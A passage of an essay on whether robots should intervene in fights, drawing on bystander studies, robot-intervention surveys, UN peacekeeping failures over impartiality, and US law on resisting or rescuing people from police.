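A robot can also try to deter an attacker. Cooney and colleagues cite research in which robots made people uncomfortable by blocking their path, moving behind them, heading straight for them or spinning on the spot. They suggest that a defender robot could use such behaviour to make an attacker stop, though it could also unnerve the victim.

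### The bystanders who tried to save George Floyd

Bystanders have much less influence when the person using force is a police officer. In Minneapolis in May 2020, Officer Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck for nine minutes and 29 seconds and killed him. Levine and colleagues combined footage from body cameras, phones and street cameras to work out what the bystanders did. In just under 12 minutes, eight people made 205 spoken attempts to intervene, 177 of them directed at the officers.

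The bystanders tended to begin with facts and judgements, such as that Floyd could not breathe, and later moved on to questions and demands. Only nine of their 205 remarks were mainly insults. One officer, Tou Thao, who was managing the crowd, answered 49 times, often to tell people to stay on the pavement or to dispute what they said. The other three officers answered six times in total, five times about where the bystanders should stand.

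Levine and colleagues blame the officers for this failure, and identify five moments when officers briefly took up the bystanders' concerns about Floyd. They argue that an assessment like "he's not responsive" is more likely to work than an order, because the police are less likely to hear it as a challenge to their authority. This reading is plausible, but it is based on one case and can't show that different words would have saved Floyd. A robot could easily follow the advice by stating what it can see, for instance that a man has stopped moving. Whether it should also disobey an officer is a separate problem.

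Several bystanders also filmed the killing, including Darnella Frazier, who was 17 and recorded for just over ten minutes. Her video did not save Floyd, but it spread around the world and set off the first protests. The bystanders' actions became important evidence at Chauvin's trial, where the prosecution presented them as witnesses trying to prevent a murder and the defence as a possible threat to the officers. A large robot rolling towards an arrest with its speaker on would make the defence's description easier to believe.

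### Effective, but not preferred

Filming is also one of the things people would most like a robot to do. Seassau, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments for *Should Delivery Robots Intervene if They Witness Civilian or Police Violence?*. In the first, they asked 80 people whether a robot should intervene, and in the second, they asked 100 people about different ways of intervening. The violence in each scene was verbal or physical and came from a civilian or the police, and the robot was wheeled or humanoid.

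Participants agreed more with a human intervening than with a robot doing so, even though they often thought the robot would be more effective. Filming was among their favourite methods of intervention.

So people care about more than who would do the job best. They may think that only a person who has to answer for it should use force on somebody, or even tell him off. They may also worry about what else a robot with such powers would do. Even if a company proved that its robot could calm fights more reliably than people do, it would still have to persuade the public that the robot should step in.

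The preference for filming makes sense on a public street, where the robot can record without touching anybody and the recording may help a court. But filming does little for the victim at the time, unless the attacker notices the camera and stops. In a home, filming could create hours of intimate video that an abusive owner could watch later. A preference about delivery robots shouldn't become a default for household robots without further research.

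Seassau and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers should treat police violence as a special case and involve communities whose members are often victims of violence. But the experiments had only 80 and 100 participants, too few to settle what a robot should do in each of the many kinds of scene they included.

### Eight cartoons in two countries

Surveys about robots that use force have had more favourable results. Cooney and colleagues showed people in Japan and the United States eight animated videos, each eight seconds long. In each, an attacker goes for a victim and a defender arrives and stops the attack. Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues had made the videos for a Japanese study published in 2022. Viewers rated how acceptable they found the defender's actions on a scale from 1 to 7.

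| Attacker | Defender | Which country accepted it more? |
|---|---|---|
| Person, pushing | Person, pushing | United States |
| Person, pushing | Humanoid robot, pushing | United States |
| Person, pushing | Driverless car, pushing | United States |
| Humanoid robot, pushing | Person, pushing | No clear difference |
| Humanoid robot, pushing | Humanoid robot, pushing | No clear difference |
| Person, lethal force | Humanoid robot, lethal force | United States |
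| Person, lethal force | Humanoid robot, pushing | Japan |
| Person, lethal force | Humanoid robot, disarming the attacker | Japan |

The average rating fell below neutral only when Japanese viewers judged the driverless car. They also preferred a human defender to a humanoid robot against the same unarmed attacker, while the Americans showed no significant preference.

In both countries, when a person attacked with lethal force, viewers preferred the robot to push or disarm him rather than use lethal force itself. Japanese viewers rated a robot that pushed or disarmed an armed attacker above a human who pushed an unarmed one. The seriousness of the attack and the mildness of the response seem to have mattered more to them than whether the defender was a machine. These preferences roughly match the legal requirements of necessity and proportionality, although the survey had no questions about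 the law.

The comparison between countries is less reliable. Women made up about half of the original Japanese sample but less than a third of the American one, and the Americans were about six years younger on average. The researchers also discarded invalid answers from 58 of the 307 Americans and only five of the 304 Japanese. Some of the apparent national difference may therefore come from who answered and how carefully.

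Either men or women might be more willing to have robots step in. Cooney and colleagues note that men tend to be more in favour of firearms and the use of force. But they also describe a survey by Gallimore and colleagues about a large robot that guarded a checkpoint with a strobe light. Women were more willing than men to have it at a hospital or on a college campus.

The videos also leave out the hardest part of the problem, because the attacker is always on the left and the defender always succeeds. Viewers never see the robot seize the wrong person. Cooney and colleagues suggest testing what people think when a robot tries to help and fails, when the victim provoked the attack, or when both people are attackers, which would all be much closer to the kitchen scenario.

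### Children fighting in a playground

*Public Perspectives on Robot Intervention* (Mital, Gnisa and colleagues, 2026) describes a less formal study that used a more ambiguous scene. In an exhibit at a public event in Karlsruhe, Germany, one poster showed two children who had started fighting during a school break, with no staff in sight. Visitors had to decide whether NAO, a small humanoid robot, should separate the children at once or call a teacher, and could write the likely consequences on a coloured note.

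Visitors hesitated to let the robot step in physically, and suggested that it watch, give a spoken warning or fetch an adult. They were much more willing to let a robot grab a child who had run into the road, the subject of another poster. Mital and colleagues conclude that people consider both how great the danger is and how well a robot can interpret the scene. A child in front of a car needs little interpretation, but two children on the ground may be fighting or playing. The paper calls that scene a fight on the poster and "roughhousing" in its findings.

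This distinction is sensible, and it suggests that the public already understands part of the problem that the *p* calculation is meant to capture. But we can't tell from the exhibit how many people held each view, because visitors left only 65 notes across four scenarios and used the colours too inconsistently for the researchers to count the votes. The researchers also collected no information about who the visitors were.

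The choice on the poster was also artificial, because a robot can call a teacher and then tell the children to stop while it waits. A real NAO might not be able to separate the children, because it is less than 60 centimetres tall and most schoolchildren could push it over. The exhibit did not explain what the robot could do, so visitors' answers depended on what they imagined it could do.

### What a questionnaire can't show

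People's beliefs about what works in a fight are unreliable. For half a century many people have believed that bystanders rarely help, but the street footage suggests that this is wrong for public places. There is no reason to think people are better at predicting how a robot would perform. Seassau and colleagues' participants rated robots as more effective, but that was a prediction, and only trials like the one in the virtual school can test it.

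Respondents also judge the fight from outside. Someone who approves of a robot restraining "the attacker" probably doesn't imagine it restraining them, perhaps by mistake, at home in front of their children. Buyers might also reject a robot that could take their partner's side, even if they approved of the idea when asked in general terms. Mital and colleagues warn that people may reason differently when they face a real robot and real consequences. Cooney and colleagues note that some of their participants may have given the answer they thought was socially acceptable.

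Public approval can't make a robot's use of force lawful, and average survey results can hide the views of the people with the most at stake. A majority might approve of robots filming every street fight, while victims of the police or of a violent partner might have good reasons to want something else. They may also know things that other respondents don't, such as what an attacker does after the helpers leave.

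Surveys are still useful for predicting how people will react to a robot. If bystanders think it should not interfere, they may pull it away from the person it is protecting. A better survey would show the same struggle from the robot's camera, starting after the first blow, and ask viewers what the robot should do before they learn who attacked whom. In some versions, viewers would then learn that the robot had restrained the victim. Comparing their answers before and after they find out would show how much their support depends on the robot being right.

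## What did peacekeepers learn about staying impartial?

United Nations peacekeepers have spent months or years standing between people who want to kill each other, while most of the fights that bystanders and robots run into last a few minutes. After the peacekeepers' worst failures, the UN published frank inquiries into what its own officials and soldiers had done. In some cases, the wish to stay impartial was one reason nobody stopped the killing.

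### How "impartial" changed its meaning

The United Nations lists three basic principles of peacekeeping. The main parties to the conflict must consent to the mission, the mission must be impartial, and it may use force only to defend itself and its mandate (the tasks the Security Council has set it).

These principles suited the first armed mission, which the UN sent to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956. The armies had agreed to stop fighting, and lightly armed soldiers watched the ceasefire line. But in the civil wars of the 1990s, militias signed agreements and broke them, and many deliberately attacked civilians, so treating everyone alike began to look like helping the attackers.

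In 2000 a UN panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi, a former foreign minister of Algeria, published what became known as the Brahimi report (United Nations, *Identical letters dated 21 August 2000 from the Secretary-General*, 2000). It kept all three principles but redefined impartiality as tied to the UN Charter and the mandate, and "not the same as neutrality or equal treatment of all parties". The panel argued that if one party "clearly and incontrovertibly" breaks a peace agreement, treating both sides equally is ineffective at best and may amount to complicity. It also warned that a party may consent only to gain time to rearm. It said peacekeepers should be able to silence a gun that is firing at them or at people in their care, not merely return shot for shot.

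The new definition depends heavily on the words "clearly and incontrovertibly". It tells peacekeepers what to do once they know who the aggressor is, but the kitchen case would also be fairly easy with that knowledge.

The UN's 2008 peacekeeping doctrine, known as the Capstone, compares a peacekeeper to a good referee, who penalises fouls. It separates "robust peacekeeping", in which a mission uses force locally with the consent of the host government or the main parties, from "peace enforcement", which doesn't need the main parties' consent. It also asks missions to explain openly why they acted, so that the side they acted against can see which rule it broke. In 2015 another panel, usually known as HIPPO, proposed judging a mission's impartiality by whether it responds to the parties' actions regardless of which party took them. The panel said the three principles should never be an excuse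 for failing to protect civilians, but it also admitted that the use of force "has divided the Membership" (United Nations, 2015).

That division remains. *Impartial Use of Force in United Nations Peacekeeping*, a scholarly article, describes wide agreement that peacekeepers need some way to use force without appearing to side with one party, but much less agreement on what it should be. Even the UN's own wording varies. The United Nations' *Principles of UN Peacekeeping* (2026), a lesson for trainees, says that "the UN does not take sides". A soldier who remembers only that sentence may well think it means not intervening.

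### Rwanda, 1994

In October 1993 the UN set up a mission in Rwanda to help carry out a peace agreement between the government and a rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front. On 6 April 1994 somebody shot down the president's plane. Extremists from the Hutu majority then murdered moderate politicians and members of the Tutsi minority, killing about 800,000 people in a hundred days. The UN had about 2,500 peacekeepers in the country when the killing began.

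The independent inquiry for the United Nations (1999) traced part of the failure in Rwanda to the mandate, which assumed that the peace agreement would hold. In January 1994 the force commander, General Roméo Dallaire, reported that an informant had told him of a plan to exterminate the Tutsi and a cache of at least 135 weapons. He wanted to seize the weapons, but headquarters in New York told him that this was outside his mandate and that he should inform the president, whose supporters were handing out arms. The inquiry did not criticise headquarters for its reading of the mandate, but found it "incomprehensible" that officials did so little afterwards. It found no evidence that they had asked the Security Council to correct the mandate.

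The mission was also too small and badly equipped. Dallaire's survey team had estimated that the mission needed 4,500 troops, but officials asked the Council for 2,548 because they thought the Council would refuse more. The United States had suggested sending a symbolic 100. Of the 22 armoured personnel carriers the mission requested, eight arrived and five worked. Two days into the killing, most units had no more than two days' drinking water.

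The peacekeepers' own governments made matters worse. After Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew the rest of its contingent, the best equipped in the mission, and campaigned for the other contingents to leave too. Within days, the Bangladeshi contingent had stopped responding to Dallaire's orders.

UN headquarters' wish to stay neutral caused harm both before and during the Rwandan genocide. Before April, headquarters consistently applied the mandate to preserve the mission's neutral role. Once the massacres began, UN leaders focused on restoring the ceasefire between the army and the rebels, as though the two sides had simply started fighting again. The United Nations (1999) inquiry calls this "a costly error of judgment" and concludes that "there can be no neutrality in the face of genocide".

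The inquiry put most of the blame on a lack of resources and will, so it would be wrong to blame the disaster on impartiality. A bolder reading of the mandate would not have given the peacekeepers more ammunition. But the inquiry thought that 2,500 soldiers should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres, and the few who stayed did save people. In less than four weeks in May and June, they moved 3,904 displaced people during the fighting in the capital.

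Some civilians would have been safer if the peacekeepers had never come. Thousands took refuge at a technical school where Belgian troops were stationed, while militiamen waited outside. Some of the troops pretended to the refugees that they were staying, but the troops left and the militia attacked. The inquiry concluded that the UN must be ready for people to expect protection when it is present, even if its mandate promises none.

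### Srebrenica, 1995

During the war in Bosnia, the Security Council declared the besieged town of Srebrenica a "safe area". Most people there were Bosniacs, or Bosnian Muslims. Bosnian Serb forces captured the town in July 1995 and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. Kofi Annan was in charge of UN peacekeeping at the time and later became Secretary-General. In that role he submitted the United Nations' *Srebrenica Report* (1999), which criticises his own decisions.

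The mandate was unrealistic from the beginning, because the Council had created the safe areas without the parties' consent and without enough troops to deter an attack. In Srebrenica, 150 lightly armed Dutch soldiers faced 2,000 Serbs with armour and artillery. The Dutch fired warning shots and flares but never shot at the attackers. Annan thought resistance might have slowed the Serbs down, but might also have led them to shell the compound where thousands of people were sheltering.

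The Dutch soldiers' superiors had told them that their own safety came before the mandate. Their commander still asked for air support several times, even after the Serbs had taken some of his men hostage. His superiors did not act on the requests, and some may never have reached them.

Annan gives four reasons why he and other senior officials were so reluctant to bomb the Serbs. They feared that bombing would make the UN look like a party to the war, that they might be unable to stop once they had started, that it would disrupt aid deliveries, and that the Serbs would take revenge on peacekeepers. Only the first reason is about impartiality. The last fear was reasonable, because the Serbs had taken UN hostages in May and June.

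Impartiality also affected what officials thought was happening. The day before the town fell, they reported that the Serbs were not attacking, when they were. They also blamed the Bosniacs for firing on a UN position when the Serbs had done it. Annan suggests that some of this reporting happened because officials tended to assume that both parties were equally at fault. In terms of the kitchen calculation, they started with *p* at 0.5 and ignored the evidence that should have changed it.

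In 1993, the Bosniacs in Srebrenica handed over some of their weapons under an agreement. When the town was attacked in 1995, they asked for the weapons back. The UN refused because, as one commander explained, defending the town was the UN's job, but it then failed to do so. The weapons were few and in poor condition, so returning them would probably not have saved the town. Still, a robot that plans to take a knife from whoever is holding it may disarm someone who needs it for protection, and the robot would then have to protect that person.

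Within two months the UN had changed course. On 28 August a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market, and two days later NATO aircraft and UN artillery began attacking Bosnian Serb positions. The UN commander had prepared by getting his last exposed troops out of Serb territory. The United Nations report describes officials in New York worrying that the UN would lose its impartiality because of the operation. The Serbs' military response was fairly light, and Annan credits the operation with helping to end the war. Croatian and Bosnian government troops were also winning ground at the time, so the bombing wasn't the only reason the war ended.

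Others drew a more cautious lesson from Srebrenica. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) complained that the Netherlands went on to choose low-risk missions that put its own soldiers' safety first. One of these, in Ethiopia and Eritrea, was not responsible for protecting local people and was supposed to leave as soon as the two countries started fighting.

### Juba, 2016

In July 2016 South Sudan's peace agreement collapsed, and government troops fought the followers of the former vice-president around a UN base in the capital, Juba. On 11 July government soldiers broke into Terrain camp, a private compound 1.2 kilometres from the base. About 70 civilians were inside, including aid workers and five UN staff. The soldiers robbed, beat and raped people, and killed at least one.

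The mission had a clear mandate to protect these people and more than 1,800 infantry at the base. Those troops were under pressure because shells had hit the base, thousands of displaced people had fled into it, and armed men were threatening its perimeter. Even so, the United Nations' *Letter dated 1 November 2016 from the Secretary-General* (2016) is damning. Residents called for help at about half past three, but every contingent refused to send a rescue force, saying that its troops were fully committed. The government's top general then provided an officer to get a rescue force through a checkpoint, but no force came.

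South Sudan's own security service got most of the residents out by about seven. Three foreign women remained, and one of them phoned UN security that night. The officer who answered was dismissive and did not call her back when her phone credit ran out. A private security company fetched the women the next morning.

The investigators blamed poor leadership, a fear of taking risks and a confused chain of command, in which contingents from China, Ethiopia, India and Nepal received conflicting orders. They did not report any worry about impartiality. The attackers belonged to the government whose consent the mission needed, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason the peacekeepers failed to help, since a government general was helping to arrange the rescue. Soldiers can fail to help for ordinary reasons, and these peacekeepers would not have gone to Terrain camp even with a better definition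 of impartiality.

### How often peacekeepers responded

Inaction was also common in less famous cases. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services examined eight missions in its *Evaluation of the implementation and results of protection of civilians mandates* (2014). UN reports from 2010 to 2013 described 507 incidents involving civilians, and the missions reported responding immediately to only 101 of them (20 per cent). The rate was 68 per cent in Abyei, a disputed area between Sudan and South Sudan, 26 per cent in Congo, and under 10 per cent in Haiti and South Sudan. In the ten deadliest attacks, which each killed at least 100 people, no mission reported acting until afterwards.

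Peacekeepers were absent from most of the 507 incidents, and where they were present, they almost never used force. Only four missions reported ever firing a warning shot, and only three reported ever firing to kill.

The figures leave out attacks that peacekeepers prevented, just as police files leave out fights that bystanders calmed down. According to Rappler, Hervé Ladsous, then the head of UN peacekeeping, objected that the UN should focus more on political solutions and that the study had neglected the role of host governments. Neither of his points explains why armed soldiers who were present did so little.

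The evaluators found that many contingents took orders from two places. When the mission gave field commanders an order, they regularly asked their own governments for advice and followed that advice even if it contradicted the order. Soldiers also feared a court martial or the loss of their pay if they were judged to have used too much force. One interviewee said, "There are penalties for action, but no penalties for inaction". The International Peace Institute's *OIOS Factsheet* (2020), which summarizes the findings, adds that some peacekeepers did not understand that they were obliged to protect civilians.

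Some officials looked for legal reasons not to act. When the M23 rebel group captured the Congolese city of Goma in November 2012, UN leaders argued that their troops could fight only in support of the Congolese army, which had run away. The troops also had a separate mandate to protect civilians, but the leaders chose not to rely on it. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services' *Inspection of the performance of missions' operational responses to Protection of Civilians* (2018) returned to the subject because a 2017 review had also identified the risk that missions would not respond as a central problem.

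### When the UN chose an enemy

The UN has also tried fighting one side. In June 1993 militiamen loyal to Mohamed Farah Aidid killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers in Somalia, and the Security Council called for the arrest of those responsible. UN and American forces then spent months hunting for Aidid. In July American helicopters attacked a house where members of his clan were meeting, and killed dozens of people. A raid in October led to a battle in which 18 American soldiers and several hundred Somalis died. The United States left within six months, and the UN followed in 1995 without having caught Aidid.

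After the disaster in Somalia, a UN commission concluded that the UN should stay out of any further peace enforcement inside countries. The UN inquiry into Rwanda describes how the deaths in Somalia made officials and governments much more reluctant to take risks in Rwanda. That reluctance contributed to the disaster there.

The UN tried again in Congo after the fall of Goma. In March 2013 Security Council Resolution 2098 created the Force Intervention Brigade, about 3,000 soldiers from South Africa, Tanzania and Malawi, and authorised it to carry out "targeted offensive operations" against armed groups. The Council said the brigade set no precedent. It fought beside the Congolese army with artillery and attack helicopters, and M23 gave up in November 2013. Evaluators from the UN Office of Internal Oversight Services credited robust peacekeeping and thought the mandate's clearer wording had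 made the difference. But Congo had also reorganised its army, and foreign governments had pressed neighbouring Rwanda to stop supporting M23.

The brigade never fought the FDLR, a militia hostile to Rwanda, as energetically as it fought M23, so it is hard to say the operation applied one rule to everybody. The victory over M23 didn't last. The group took up arms again in late 2021, recaptured Goma in January 2025 and took the city of Bukavu in February. According to UN experts, several thousand Rwandan soldiers were fighting alongside it, which Rwanda denied. The brigade was still in the country but could not stop the advance.

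Congo and Rwanda signed a peace agreement in Washington in December 2025, and within a week M23 had taken another city, Uvira. It later withdrew but still held Goma and Bukavu in early 2026. The Security Council has extended the UN mission's mandate to 20 December 2026 and authorised it to support a ceasefire. The mission may therefore end up monitoring a truce with M23, which it was once given a brigade to defeat.

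### Betts against half-measures

Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in *The Delusion of Impartial Intervention* (1994) that outsiders can end a war in two ways. They can help one side win, which may take only limited force, or they can stay impartial, take complete control and impose a settlement on everyone, which takes a lot of force. Governments usually prefer to stay impartial and use limited force. Betts thought this tends to prolong the war, because the outsiders do enough to keep either side from winning but not enough to make them stop trying. He accepted that traditional peacekeeping can work once the parties have decided to make peace.

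Bosnia fits his argument well. For three years, peacekeepers delivered aid while an arms embargo covered all of the former Yugoslavia. Annan admits that the embargo left the Serbs with overwhelming military dominance. The fighting ended only after outsiders used force against one side.

Applied to a home, Betts's argument implies that a robot too weak to hold two people apart should either back one of them or stay out of it. The argument fits a home less well than a war because it assumes that delay achieves nothing. In a war, often nobody else is coming, but in a house the police or a neighbour may arrive within minutes. A robot that keeps two people apart until then has helped, even if it hasn't settled their quarrel. The argument applies better to a remote farmhouse, or to a couple who fight every week and whose robot separates them each time.

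### Why the Red Cross stays neutral

The International Committee of the Red Cross is neutral, meaning it doesn't take sides in wars. Its principles also include impartiality, which means helping people according to their needs. Neutrality helps it keep working, because the warring sides would stop letting Red Cross staff visit prisoners and cross front lines if they thought the staff were helping the enemy. To keep this access, the organisation usually raises abuses in private, and its staff generally don't testify in criminal trials.

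This approach has serious drawbacks. In October 1942 the committee decided not to make a public appeal about Nazi persecution, and it has since called its response to the Holocaust a failure. Some of the French doctors who helped found MSF in 1971 had worked for the Red Cross in the Nigerian civil war and objected to its silence. In 1994 MSF publicly called for armed intervention in Rwanda, arguing that doctors can't stop a genocide.

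Aid workers also worry about armed peacekeepers who call themselves impartial. Humanitarian Practice Network's *The Brahimi report* points out that peacekeeping is by definition political, since governments agree on the resolutions that send the troops. If local fighters can't tell the soldiers from aid workers, they may shoot at both. Aid workers raised the same fear about the brigade in Congo.

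Neutrality is therefore most useful to someone who needs both sides' permission and expects to come back, such as a robot that carries medicine through a city at war. A household robot might be in the same position, because an abuser who thinks it will take his victim's side can unplug it before he attacks. But if the robot does nothing during attacks so that it can stay in the house, it protects nobody, whereas the Red Cross's silence at least lets it get food and letters to prisoners.

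### Can the prospect of rescue start fights?

Alan Kuperman, another American political scientist, argued in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008) that the prospect of rescue can cause the violence it is supposed to stop. ("Moral hazard" is an insurance term for people's tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the cost.) A vulnerable group that expects foreign help may start a rebellion it would otherwise have thought hopeless. The state then retaliates against civilians, and the help may come too late. Kuperman based this largely on Bosnia and Kosovo, where he interviewed leaders who said they had counted on intervention. He proposed that outsiders refuse to help rebels unless the state's retaliation is grossly disproportionate.

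Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams replied in *On the limits of moral hazard* (2012) that the theory predicts more rebellions as governments promise to protect civilians, but the evidence shows no such increase. Intervention is also too rare and unpredictable for most rebels to count on, and people usually rebel for more local reasons. This is a good answer to the general theory, although a few cases like Kosovo may still fit it.

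Robots might be more vulnerable to this problem than governments are. The Security Council decides each case separately, but every copy of a household robot would follow the same rule, and owners could learn it by trial and error. If the robot always restrains whoever throws the first punch, someone can provoke a partner into throwing it. Kuperman's remedy adapts quite well to robots, which could respond to how dangerous each person's conduct is now and give little weight to who struck first.

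### Do peacekeepers save lives?

Inquiries study failures, so they can't show what missions achieve on average. Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon tried to measure this in *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War* (2013). They compared the number of UN personnel in African civil wars each month from 1991 to 2008 with the number of civilians that governments and rebels deliberately killed. With other factors held constant, their model predicts about 106 civilian deaths a month where the UN has no troops and fewer than two where it has 8,000. Increasing UN police from zero to 200 lowers the predicted monthly deaths from about 96 to 14. Larger numbers of unarmed observers, however, were associated with more killing.

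The same researchers found in 2014 that sending 10,000 troops reduced deaths in battle by more than 70 per cent. Hanne Fjelde, Hultman and Desirée Nilsson (2019) compared places within countries and found that peacekeepers reduced rebel attacks on civilians but had much less influence on governments. This roughly fits the principle of consent, because a mission that fights the host government may have to leave.

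None of these researchers could send peacekeepers to wars at random, so their results may partly reflect which wars the UN chose. Most research suggests that it tends to choose hard ones, which would make its missions look less effective than they are. Timing also makes the effect of a mission hard to measure, because troops often arrive slowly and violence may already be falling by the time a mission reaches full strength. In *The Promise of Peacekeeping* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Christoph Mikulaschek dealt with this by using the rotation of African countries through the Security Council, which affects where the UN sends troops but has little to do with how violent a particular war is. They also found that peacekeepers protect civilians.

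The direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size. Few missions in the 2013 data had 8,000 troops, so the drop from 106 deaths to fewer than two depends heavily on the model. Michael Gilligan and Ernest Sergenti (2008) compared similar wars with and without UN missions. They found that the missions helped peace last after a war, but found no evidence that they shortened ongoing wars.

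These results are compatible with the finding that missions responded to only a fifth of incidents, because the oversight office counted attacks that took place, while the statistical studies also reflect attacks that troops prevented by being nearby. Much of the benefit of peacekeeping seems to come from patrolling, keeping armed groups apart and making attacks riskier, and relatively little from shooting.

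### From a battalion to one robot

The statistics are of very little use for predicting the effect of a single robot. The missions that reduced killing had thousands of armed soldiers, and a machine that watches and records is more like the unarmed observers. Some people may still behave better in front of a camera, but peacekeeping data can't show whether they do.

A robot also lacks most of what makes a peacekeeper's position legitimate. A peacekeeping mission has a mandate from the Security Council and the consent of the main parties to the war. A household robot has only its terms of service and the consent of the owner who bought it, and the other person in the kitchen may never have had a say. The robot may also have only seconds to act, while UN officials had almost three months between Dallaire's warning and the genocide. Its one small advantage is that a slow chain of command can't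 delay it unless its maker gives it one.

Some lessons do apply on a small scale. HIPPO's test is based on what people do, not who they are, so it suits a robot whose owner may be the aggressor. The robot can follow the Capstone's advice about openness by telling everyone in the house beforehand what it will do if somebody picks up a weapon, and by explaining why when it acts. The fate of the refugees at the school is another reason for the robot's maker to be plain about what the robot can't do.

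Companies may face the same lopsided penalties as the soldiers in the 2014 evaluation. If a robot grabs the wrong person, the victim can sue the company that made it, but if the robot stands still while somebody dies, a lawsuit is much harder to win because the law seldom requires a bystander to step in. A company that responds only to this risk will build a robot that does nothing and describe its inaction as impartiality.

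## What if the police, or the agent's owner, are one side of the fight?

A company can avoid deciding who is in the right in a fight by building its robot to do nothing, or to defer to someone with a better claim to decide, usually a police officer. Officers train for violent encounters, and the law lets them detain people. An officer may also know of things the robot can't see, such as an arrest warrant for the man on the ground. If the officer gets it wrong, the victim can complain or sue, and a prosecutor can bring charges.

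If a robot overrode the police whenever its software's assessment differed from theirs, its maker would have a private power to use force against public officials wherever it had sold one. Criminals could exploit this by tricking the robot into classifying the officers as the attackers.

These arguments are strong when the officer is breaking up someone else's fight, but weaker when the officer is one of the people fighting and so is judging their own conduct. Accountability afterwards is also less reliable than it sounds. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), a summary of a meeting of lawyers and computer scientists, lists reasons why lawsuits restrain American officials only weakly. They include immunity rules, employers who pay their officers' damages, and citizens' limited ability to help themselves, since many states have abolished the right to resist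 an unlawful arrest.

### Resisting an unlawful arrest

The old common law let people use force against an unlawful arrest. The Model Penal Code dropped that right in 1962 because people had better ways to challenge an arrest, and those who fought back would probably get hurt without preventing it, according to the police news site Police1. A 1999 article quoted in JURIST's *A Knee on All Americans* (2020) counted 39 states without the right, while Police1 counts 14 that still had it in 2012. The two counts don't quite match, perhaps because some states keep the right only for certain charges. Georgia's highest court upheld the right in 2020, at least for charges of obstruction or interfering with government property, according to *GA retains common law that permits resistance to unlawful arrest*.

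One court, quoted in Snopes' *Right to Resist Unlawful Arrest*, thought it "not too much to ask" that people submit first and go to court later. That is reasonable for someone wrongly jailed overnight, since a court can award damages, but much less so for someone an officer is choking. According to Nolo's *Resisting Arrest When Police Use Excessive Force*, most states therefore let people defend themselves against excessive force that could kill or seriously injure them. The Texas Legislature's *Penal Code* forbids resisting even an unlawful arrest by someone the person knows is an officer, unless the officer first uses or attempts more force than necessary.

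### Rescuing someone from the police

The law on rescuers varies from state to state. *State of New Mexico v. Sarita Jones*, a 2020 New Mexico Court of Appeals case, began when police answered a call about a family argument. Jones's son Corey went back into the house, then opened the door and shouted at his brother and at Sergeant Aguilar, who was crossing the lawn. Aguilar drew a taser and ordered Corey to the ground. He knew of a warrant for Corey's arrest but didn't mention it. Corey backed away with his hands raised. Jones mistook the officers' tasers for guns, tried to get between the officers and her son, and grabbed Aguilar's wrist. Aguilar fired and hit her instead of Corey.

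The trial judge refused to let the jury consider whether Jones was defending her son, and the jury convicted her of battery on an officer. The appeal court ordered a new trial. It held that people may defend others from excessive police force, and that a jury should decide whether a reasonable officer would have used the force these officers used. That depends on how serious the crime was, whether Corey threatened anyone, and whether he was resisting or fleeing.

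Rescuers take a bigger risk in North Carolina. In *State v. Anderson* (1979), witnesses for Robert Anderson said he put a hand on an officer's shoulder during his girlfriend's arrest and told the officer she had done nothing, and that the officers then attacked him. The state's Court of Appeals granted him a new trial but held that anyone who helps a person under arrest does so "at his own peril". If the officers were using lawful force, even a reasonable mistake is no defence, much as in *People v. Young*. The judges feared that one well-intentioned bystander could provoke officers into deadly retaliation or set off a hostile crowd.

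That fear applies even more to a robot, whose intentions are harder to read than a mother's. An officer may shoot at it while people are standing behind it. A robot in the Joneses' house would have seen a man with his hands up and two drawn weapons, and would have known nothing about the warrant. It should not touch officers or get between them and a suspect. It could still say aloud that Corey's hands were raised, keep recording, and call an ambulance if someone got hurt.

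This rule can have terrible results in a case like George Floyd's, where bystanders pleaded with the officers for minutes without effect. A robot that pushed Derek Chauvin off him might have saved his life. Armed officers would probably have stopped the robot, though, and an exception for such cases would also lead robots to intervene in arrests that are much harder to judge.

Chauvin's colleagues were in a far better position to stop him. American law requires officers to intervene when they see a colleague using excessive force and have a realistic opportunity to prevent the harm. NCSL's *Legal Duties and Liabilities* lists six states with similar statutes, and Kaufman's *Officer Duty to Intervene Laws* lists 24 state or local laws of this kind. In 2022 a federal jury convicted two of the officers at the scene, Tou Thao and J. Alexander Kueng, of failing to intervene. A robot can therefore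 direct its warnings to officers who aren't using force, or ask a dispatcher to send a supervisor. It would still be deferring to the police, but not to the officer whose conduct is in doubt.

### Orders to leave and orders to help

A robot can obey an officer without joining the fight. If an officer tells it to move back, obeying usually does little harm even when the officer is in the wrong, because the robot can keep filming from across the street. Some officers may want the robot gone because it is a witness, but a robot that stayed put for that reason would also get in the way of rescues.

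An order to hold a suspect down is more serious, because the robot becomes part of an assault if the arrest is unlawful. Texas law lets a person use force to help with an arrest if an officer is present and directs them to, and if they reasonably believe the arrest is lawful. A robot has no belief that a court could assess, so it is unclear whether this rule protects its owner.

Texas has stricter rules for force that involves a drone. Its law-enforcement defences then cover only people who work for a police agency that has filed a policy on such force, and they never cover deadly force by an autonomous drone. Whether a household robot counts as a drone depends on a definition elsewhere in state law. If it does, a homeowner could not rely on these defences when the robot pinned somebody down.

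A robot should refuse to use force for the police, because officers can usually call colleagues and a robot that always refuses can't be used in an unlawful beating. An order to unlock a door is harder to judge, because opening it may help officers reach a victim or enter illegally. If someone inside is calling for help, the robot should open the door. Otherwise it should leave the decision to the people who live there.

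### Is he really a police officer?

KABC's *FBI warns of people impersonating ICE agents to commit violent crimes* (November 2025) described an FBI bulletin about criminals who posed as agents of ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Some wore jackets or shirts with its initials. The FBI said the impersonators had committed robberies, kidnappings and sexual assaults.

Real officers can also be hard to identify. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that New York can't ban federal agents from covering their faces or make them wear visible identification (KSL, *Judge rules New York can't ban federal agents from wearing face coverings*). In October an appeals court ruled that California can't force federal agents to identify themselves with state-approved badges (Bilyk, 2026, *CA can't prosecute ICE agents who don't wear visible badges*).

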